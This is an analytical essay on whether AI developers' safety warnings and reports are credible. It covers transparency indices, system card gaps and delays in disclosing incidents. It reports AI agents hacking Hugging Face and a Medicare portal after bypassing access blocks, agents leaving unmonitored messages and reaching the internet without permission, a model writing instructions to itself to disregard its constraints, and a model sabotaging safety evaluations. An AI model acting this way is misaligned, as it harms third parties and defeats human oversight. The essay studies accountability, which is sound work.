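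A visible accident might persuade people better than a warning, but the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose. It could do that by leading governments to impose liability, for example.

These models also bear on the common objection that companies keep building the thing they say is dangerous. Fudenberg (2026) recalls in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In Fudenberg's model, two firms that would each rather stop if the other did may still race when they don't trust each other enough. A worried company might therefore keep building, but so would an unworried one, so continuing to build is poor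 evidence of whether a company is worried.

### What Amodei warned of and who agreed

Amodei gave two reasons for his warning. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

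He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He didn't ask for a halt. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

The heads of several rival companies supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Altman said pacing would be "well worth this cost", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

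Under the early-warning model, this support makes Amodei's warning somewhat more credible, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have advanced models of their own and can judge much of what he described. It also counts against the idea that Anthropic was trying to slow a race it was losing, since companies that expected to overtake it would have had little reason to agree. But the leading companies might all benefit from a slowdown that made it harder for others to catch up.

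The US government was much less receptive. President Trump called the fears "a hoax". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said the country could not pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His argument resembles the hysteresis trap, with countries in place of labs. The warning still had some effect, since the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged steps similar to Amodei's.

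### The charge of self-interest

Critics most often accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic drug could pass it. David Sacks, who formerly led the Trump administration's AI policy, accused Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei of capture and told AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests felt like a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

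Others see the warnings as advertising. The blogger Rod Trent describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more moderate version of the charge. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf adds that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt practices it already has.

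Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Fortune, 2026). An earlier Anthropic proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, partly supports him. It would apply only to companies that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

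Such rules would exempt almost any start-up, so the comparison with generic drugs is weak. They would still affect a well-funded challenger, which might spend a billion dollars on research long before it earned much. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that newcomers could not afford heavy regulation and that models anyone can download may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. The exemptions weaken the argument about newcomers more than the one about downloadable models.

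Some of the accusations also contradict each other. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If the rules would do that, asking for them goes against a developer's commercial interest, which makes its warning more believable. But if Sacks is right that the rules would protect Anthropic, they won't bankrupt it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers Trump's question by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

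Sacks also said that the companies want to slow down because they face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. This may well be true, but a company whose models were harmless would have little liability to fear, so a warning made out of self-interest can still be honest.

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, who considers the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to build AI. If regulators discount Amodei's warnings because of his job, they should also discount Huang's reassurance.

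### The case that the worry is sincere

Scott Alexander defends the companies' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), arguing that experts with no ties to them are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Most of them were academics. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear to sell products, although worried researchers may have been more willing to respond. It doesn't support Amodei's specific claim about the internet, which the survey didn't cover.

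Alexander also shows that Amodei's concern came before his commercial interest. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped organisations could cooperate. Several people have also risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

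This makes it unlikely that the warnings are simply a marketing plan. But it doesn't rebut Karpf's argument, because he already accepts that Amodei is sincere. Someone can hold a belief for years and, once he runs a company, favour the remedies that suit the company. Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't depend on bad faith, because in it a sincere person who wants much stricter rules than the regulator does is as hard to believe as a cynical one.

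Regulators have reason to take a warning seriously even if they suspect the developer would have issued it regardless. Suppose 30% of models are hazardous, half of developers warn only when their model is hazardous, and the other half always warn. Out of 100 models, developers warn about all 30 hazardous ones and 35 of the safe ones. A warning therefore raises the probability of a hazard from 30% to 30/65, or about 46%.

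### What evidence would separate the two explanations

A warning is more convincing if it hurts the company that gives it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* does rather poorly on this test, because Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Its most damaging example was a rival's accident, although he mentioned less severe incidents at Anthropic. A company risks more by reporting its own embarrassing failures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds such admissions in the risk reports of several leading developers but worries that a company could easily write a report that avoided them.

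The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is less open to these criticisms. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with AI regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's suggestion that he wants protection from lawsuits. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would restrict Anthropic, as one of the leaders, and goes further than the 14-day wait the company is currently trying out. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic only recommends what it already does therefore applies less to the second essay than to the first.

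Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay cost.

Investors showed no obvious alarm. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier in November, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that they rose 5% on the day of the second essay. But the shares had been volatile all week, so one day's rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the warning. An essay about danger can evidently also advertise a product. Amodei had also written that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software from outside suppliers, and according to Mynavi News the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell.

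Regulators can also ask whether a warning is specific enough to be proved wrong. The forecast about the internet gives a window of March to September 2027, 6 to 12 months after the first essay. But Amodei said only that a swarm could be capable of a takeover by then. If nothing happens, he could reasonably say that the ability existed but nobody used it, or that better safeguards prevented the attack. The warning would be easier to check if he had given a probability and named a test, such as how many computers a group of agents can seize in a simulated network.

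Amodei's two reasons also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on his account of it. Recursive self-improvement is much harder to observe. The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. A regulator would have to see the company's own measurements.

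Amodei conceded part of this in 2025, when answering the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that people could verify some of the company's claims now, while others would depend on the future. He also said there that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A regulator that recorded such forecasts and compared them with later events would learn how much each developer exaggerates, though this would take years.

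## What do published safety reports show and omit?

Safety reports mostly describe tests that have already happened, so they are easier to check than warnings about the future. Several groups of researchers have compared what developers include in these reports. Most of the documents they read date from 2025 or earlier, so their findings mainly describe practice before the incidents of 2026, and some companies may report better or worse now.

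### Capabilities get more attention than risks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency, looking at each one's flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. A company got one point for each item it disclosed from a list of 100, which ranged from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

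The companies averaged about 41 points. They earned 40% of the available points for information about what their models can do and 32% for information about risks. A regulator would probably care most about whether a company tested its model before release and published the results at release, and the gap there is much wider. Twelve companies did this for capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did it for risks.

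| Number of companies (out of 13) that published | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, so five of them described safeguards without showing whether they work.

Wan and colleagues think companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, and withhold risk results because these could lead to lawsuits. That is plausible, but the index records only what companies published and can't show their reasons.

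Changes to the index probably explain at least part of the fall from the previous year's average score of 58. Of the 100 items, 55 were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. They also added companies that scored poorly, such as xAI, which scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which the new items could easily explain, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The clearest evidence of a decline in transparency is that some companies stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reports how much computing power and energy it used for training.

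A high score is also poor evidence that a company's models are safe. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It estimated that one of its models cost $10 million to build, far less than a state-of-the-art model costs, so it may have less to hide. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models a regulator is more likely to worry about, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

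### Many agents have no safety report of their own

A developer can report thoroughly on a model but omit the product that people use. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software or websites, combines a model with tools, memory and rules about when to ask permission. The AI Agent Index examined 30 leading agents, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) summarises the results.

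Only four of the agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no outside testing for 23. Agents that browse the web for a user had the most missing safety information, with 64% of items blank, compared with 43% for chat agents. This gap is worrying because browser agents are also among the most autonomous and can buy things or log into accounts before anyone notices a mistake.

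All four system cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models also run almost all the other non-Chinese agents in the index. A regulator can therefore learn something about an agent from the report on its underlying model. But a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently when it can read a hostile web page and act on its hidden instructions. Developers had documented weaknesses to such attacks, called prompt injection, for only two of the 30 agents.

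The index covered only developers worth more than $1 billion, so lack of money is an unconvincing excuse. Leon Staufer, who led the research, called the contrast between what developers publish about capabilities and what they publish about safety a weak form of "safety washing". Because the index counts published information, it can't show how many of these agents are unsafe, or how many developers ran tests without publishing the results.

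### Why developers stop reporting

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, asked developers about their reasons. They also read 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

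Developers' reports scored an average of 0.72, and outside studies averaged 2.62. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the sources. A developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out, but an outside study entered the sample because it had evaluated one of the subjects, so it could hardly score zero. The comparison shows that outsiders study their chosen subjects in detail, not that they cover everything developers miss. Outsiders can't fill some of those gaps. For instance, only about 12% of developers' reports covered the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders could add little without the companies' records.

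Some kinds of reporting have declined. Meta published detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for Llama 4. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that developers could measure it. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said that companies often run evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

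These interviews took place in September 2025, and Reuel and colleagues don't claim that the interviewees were representative. The interviews covered social harms rather than cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company might be more careful with those two hazards because they could do much more damage, and it might also have more to lose by publishing. The interviews are still useful because they provide motives, which researchers who only read documents have to guess.

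### Promises to publish and actual publication

A regulator can use a safety framework to learn in advance which results to expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, call the criteria an aspirational standard, so low scores are unsurprising in such a young field.

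Companies' scores for committing to share test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised summaries for the public, governments, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. All 12 companies scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression. A favourable quotation from an outsider in a system card is therefore weaker evidence if the outsider was not also free to publish criticism.

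Companies may publish less or more than they promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. Google DeepMind did not commit to publishing its results but did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator that read only the frameworks would have misjudged what both companies would disclose.

The scores have other weaknesses. A company earns points for describing a process even if the process is badly designed. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score applies to an old version of its policy, which the company has since replaced with one that is weaker in places, as described earlier.

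The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The leading companies did better at sharing information than at assessing risks; Anthropic, for example, got a B+ for information sharing and a C+ for risk assessment.

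Anthropic's B+ for information sharing reflects more than how much it reveals about hazards, because the grade also covers matters such as a company's position on new laws and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much any one item mattered. Five companies answered the institute's survey and four did not, so the experts had more information about some companies than others.

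Rankings also depend on what researchers measure. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both could be right, since they assessed different things. A regulator would learn more from the individual findings than from the final grades.

### Inside the most detailed reports

Even companies that publish their tests can leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how three companies reported their tests of whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons. It used STREAM, a standard for what such reports should include, such as the number of questions, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how human experts score on the test and what result would count as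 dangerous.

Three researchers chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Usually, two of the researchers assessed each test separately. All three researchers then discussed the results and sent them to the companies for comment.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company did at least part of what the standard asks. But no company came close to 16 on any single test. OpenAI's best result was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Each could improve its reports by including what the others already publish, which suggests that neither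 cost nor secrecy explains most of these gaps.

None of the companies met the other seven criteria. No report included a sample question, a statement of what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, or full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Those details matter most, because without them a regulator can't estimate what share of hazardous models the test would catch.

Sample questions would also help readers judge how hard a test is. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and a reader can't tell whether these required textbook facts or a plan that would take an expert weeks. A company might reasonably worry that publishing the questions would help attackers or let future models learn the answers, but publishing one sample with the dangerous parts removed would avoid most of that risk.

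The study covers only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, and McCaslin also helped create the standard. It leaves out experiments with human volunteers and open-ended attempts to get dangerous help from a model, which may be better evidence of danger than a set of questions. Audit cards, a format that Staufer and others proposed in 2025, would extend this kind of reporting to outside audits by recording who the auditors were, what access they had and who reviewed their work.

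### When the results do not support the conclusion

Zach Stein-Perlman, whose websites tracking AI companies' safety work helped inspire the Future of Life Institute's index, makes the more serious criticism that developers' test results often don't support the safety conclusions they draw from them. For example, a developer reports that its model did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, then concludes that the model is not too dangerous to release, but doesn't explain how the results support that conclusion.

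Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test, but the results overall are still much less comforting than DeepMind's original chart.

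A model that scores well below experts probably can't replace an expert, so a low score can help rule out a hazard. A high score can't rule one out, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a written test doesn't measure. If both safe and hazardous models now beat the experts, the test no longer distinguishes them, and the result shouldn't change a regulator's estimate of the hazard.

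The developer may have relied on other evidence, such as the judgement of specialists who spent weeks with the model, and that could be a good reason to release it. If so, the developer should present that evidence as its reason, or at least show it to the regulator, because the published scores were not the basis for its decision.

A test can also fail to show that a model has improved. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so that a better model could no longer score higher.

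This is not good evidence that OpenAI tried to mislead, because it had said which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI also clearly explained a change it made to another test, so it was not careless about such things in general. Both numbers were accurate, but a reader who didn't know the virology test well would still have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

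### Tracing one claim in the Mythos 5 system card

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and summarised its findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Simula assessed the document and did not test the models.

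The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate their own behaviour. Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely to do this as older versions. Anthropic included the finding in its card, but Simula's researchers say it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They consider this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

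Whether "seven times" describes a small problem or a very large one depends on the starting rate. In 10,000 research tasks, a company should expect 70 compromised ones instead of 10 if the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.7%, and 3,500 instead of 500 if it rose from 5% to 35%. The institute's earlier study of four models found no confirmed sabotage, so the starting rate may be low, but the two studies may have used different tests.

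The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose the institute ran each model equally often and saw one case with the older model and seven with Mythos 5. Even if the models were equally prone to this behaviour, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. With 10 cases against 70, chance would be a hopeless explanation. To judge whether the result supports a reassuring conclusion, a regulator would need:

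- both rates and the number of attempts behind them
- the name of the older model and confirmation that both had the same tools and instructions
- the rule for deciding that a model had compromised a task, and some examples
- how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test
- whether Anthropic released the same version that the institute tested
- what result would have made Anthropic delay or restrict the model

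The last item is easy to overlook. Without it, the regulator would know how often the model misbehaved but not how Anthropic decided that this was acceptable. Anthropic might have a good reason, such as that its monitoring catches nearly all such cases before they do harm. The regulator would then need to see a test of the monitoring.

Some other results in the card would be even harder to check, because they depend on Anthropic's own testing software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public can't use. Simula's researchers also report that Anthropic added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This may be a sensible precaution against misuse, but an outsider who tested the public model could underestimate what it can do without the safeguard. A regulator should therefore ask whether the safeguard was on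 during each test.

Simula's researchers did find that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination. The researchers found similar declines in safety reporting in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem extends across the industry.

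Anthropic also corrected the card two days after publishing it and listed the changes. The first version had the wrong model's name on figures in three places and misstated the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test. These seem to have been honest mistakes, but a regulator that had saved only the first version could use the list to find them. Some companies have revised their safety frameworks without announcing it, so regulators had no such list to check.

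### Bad news that developers chose to publish

Anthropic deserves some credit for including the UK institute's finding. A developer has little reason to invent a result that makes its newest model look worse than the previous one, so regulators can usually trust such results more than favorable ones from the same company.

OpenAI deserves particular credit for reporting that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch it planning something it shouldn't do, so OpenAI was admitting that one of its safeguards had become less reliable. The admission concerned its flagship product, and customers as well as regulators could read it. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem, since even the UK institute did not have GPT-5's full written reasoning when it studied that model.

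In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" because of recent incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests. Reporting this also went against its interest, but less so, because the incidents were already public and expressing complete confidence a few weeks after them would have looked foolish.

Admissions like these are good evidence about the particular problem, but they don't show that the developer has disclosed everything. A company could admit a moderate problem to appear candid while keeping quiet about a worse one. Counting admissions would also be misleading, because it can make a developer that searches harder look worse. Suppose two models each have ten serious flaws. One developer searches hard, finds eight and publishes six. The other finds two and publishes both. The first has published three times as many flaws for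 an equally flawed model, even though it withheld two. If a regulator punished it for the higher count, both developers would learn to search less.

### What a gap in a report can mean

A system card may contain no result for a hazard for at least three reasons: the developer never ran the test, hid a bad result, or withheld the result for security. None of the studies of published documents can reliably distinguish between these. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor safety practice, and that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful.

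Google's score is easy to misread. Google was not among the four companies that Wan and colleagues credited with testing a flagship model, such as Gemini 2.5, for risks before release and reporting the results at release. But Google DeepMind did publish chemical and biological tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Reed and colleagues analysed, so it did not miss the point for a complete lack of risk tests. The item requires both early testing and prompt publication, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes late gets the same zero as one that never tests.

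Suppose 50 system cards give no result for a biological weapons test. In 30 cases the developer didn't run the test, in 10 it hid a bad result, and in 10 it withheld the result for security reasons. A regulator who knew these counts could put the chance that the developer of any one of these cards hid a bad result at 10 in 50, or 20%.

If all the developers had promised in their safety frameworks to run the test, perhaps only five would have skipped it. The chance that a missing result was a bad one the developer had withheld would then be 10 in 25, or 40%. If independent experts also confirmed every genuine security reason for withholding a result, only 15 gaps would remain unexplained, and 10 of them (67%) would be withheld bad results. The regulator could investigate those 15 first.

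STREAM already uses something like the second step. A developer that leaves out a sensitive detail can still get credit if a third party vouches for what is missing. This helps the regulator judge whether the developer is being honest, but it doesn't make the model safer, and a result too dangerous to publish may well be a sign of a hazardous model.

Some apparent gaps in disclosure may exist only because researchers missed a document. Six of the companies in the transparency index did not prepare a report for it, so Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent repeat the search. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 items, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on an average of eight. After the companies responded to their initial scores, the average score rose by almost 10 points.

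Asking companies directly can also produce information that no search would have found. In the earlier study of promises to the White House, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about protecting their model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed their security measures. The figures are not directly comparable because the two groups of companies are different. But Wan and colleagues say that some of the companies published this information because of the index, which suggests that at least part of the earlier silence was not due to a lack of security or a need for secrecy.

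## How quickly and fully did developers disclose the incidents of 2026?

A regulator rarely finds out why a test result is missing from a system card, but a company's account of an incident can be easier to check. If the company's AI agents break into someone else's computers, the victim may have its own records, and investigators can compare the dates in them with the dates the company gave.

The table covers four incidents that began in developers' tests. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack. Most of the dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Anthropic entry is based on Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google confirmed its incident only after a press report.

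| What happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told victims or authorities | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face (the attack), OpenAI (its role) |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
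| Anthropic models breached three organisations, from April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An incident in a Google test, May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press |

In three of the four cases, at least three months passed between the first event and public disclosure. That delay includes both the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to report it. Regulators need to know both, because slow detection suggests poor monitoring and slow reporting suggests reluctance to share bad news.

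### Hugging Face: slow to notice, quick to tell

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating strange activity on its own systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials.

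OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day, which is about as fast as anyone could ask. However, its technical report shows that staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
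- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the following day.

These facts don't show that OpenAI knew about an attack on Hugging Face before 20 July. The company says the leaders handling the July outage did not understand how significant the agents' messages were, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But those signals were already evidence of a hazard. A regulator that learned of the 27 June alert that day would have had two weeks before the attack to ask why the tests were continuing.

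OpenAI took another five weeks to publish the full account. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that details were still coming out piecemeal, including in a seven-point update to OpenAI's first post. OpenAI gave a presentation on 5 August and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. This timing isn't suspicious in itself, because a company must either wait until it understands everything or publish early and add to its account later.

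OpenAI is candid about its mistakes in the technical report, but its blog post of the same day omits the 27 June alert from a timeline of 16 events, although it links to the full report. The technical report identifies one of the other affected companies only as "Organization 1". Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover the warnings in May and June, which are the most useful evidence of how careful the company was.

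### Medicare: 84 days before the first email

The Australian case is worse for OpenAI. An internal model was researching public spending on medicines when the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The model got around the blocks and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and Australian ministers called the impact low.

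OpenAI emailed the Australian government 84 days after the breach. It had documented the case internally by 12 August, so it took at most 55 days to learn of the breach and then at least 29 more to tell the government.

Late discovery seems to explain the first part of the delay. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the breach during that review. Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed it either.

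The 29 days are harder to excuse, even though a review of that size probably produced many leads and OpenAI needed time to work out what the model had done. After a month, OpenAI sent a message about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where the public reports possible security flaws. The inbox attracts hoaxes, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, check it once a day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Sam Altman had acknowledged OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

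The email described the breach and offered a briefing. But KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical meeting on 22 September.

Another two weeks passed between the email and Albanese's public announcement, and the government caused much of that delay. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the email and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security had written that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. OpenAI's public silence during those two weeks is therefore weak evidence that it was hiding something. A regulator that judges a company by the date of public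 disclosure should first check whether officials had asked it to wait.

### What the dates cannot show

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find breaches it had missed. Or Anthropic may have known for months and decided that the news would now do less damage. The first explanation reflects poorly on Anthropic's monitoring but fairly well on its openness, while the second reflects fairly well on its monitoring but poorly on its openness. Knowing when Anthropic staff first recognised the breaches would help a regulator choose between these explanations.

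Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

Outsiders have uncovered incidents that a developer had not announced. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct the events because the wiki kept an edit history.

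The table contains only incidents that somebody made public, and agents that stay inside a developer's own network leave nothing for a victim or a researcher to find. For incidents that are still secret, the delay is still growing. The four cases therefore can't establish the industry's typical delay, which is probably longer than they suggest.

### OpenAI's reporting scheme

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited to combine several cases in one report or include them in a new model's system card. It now intends to publish sooner, even if it hasn't fully explained or fixed the behaviour. That would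 be a considerable improvement, since a company can almost always justify a delay by saying that it is still investigating.

The first six reports cover the following cases, all involving unreleased models or training runs. Most details come from *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026).

- A model related to Astra added unauthorised instructions to summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks. Some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
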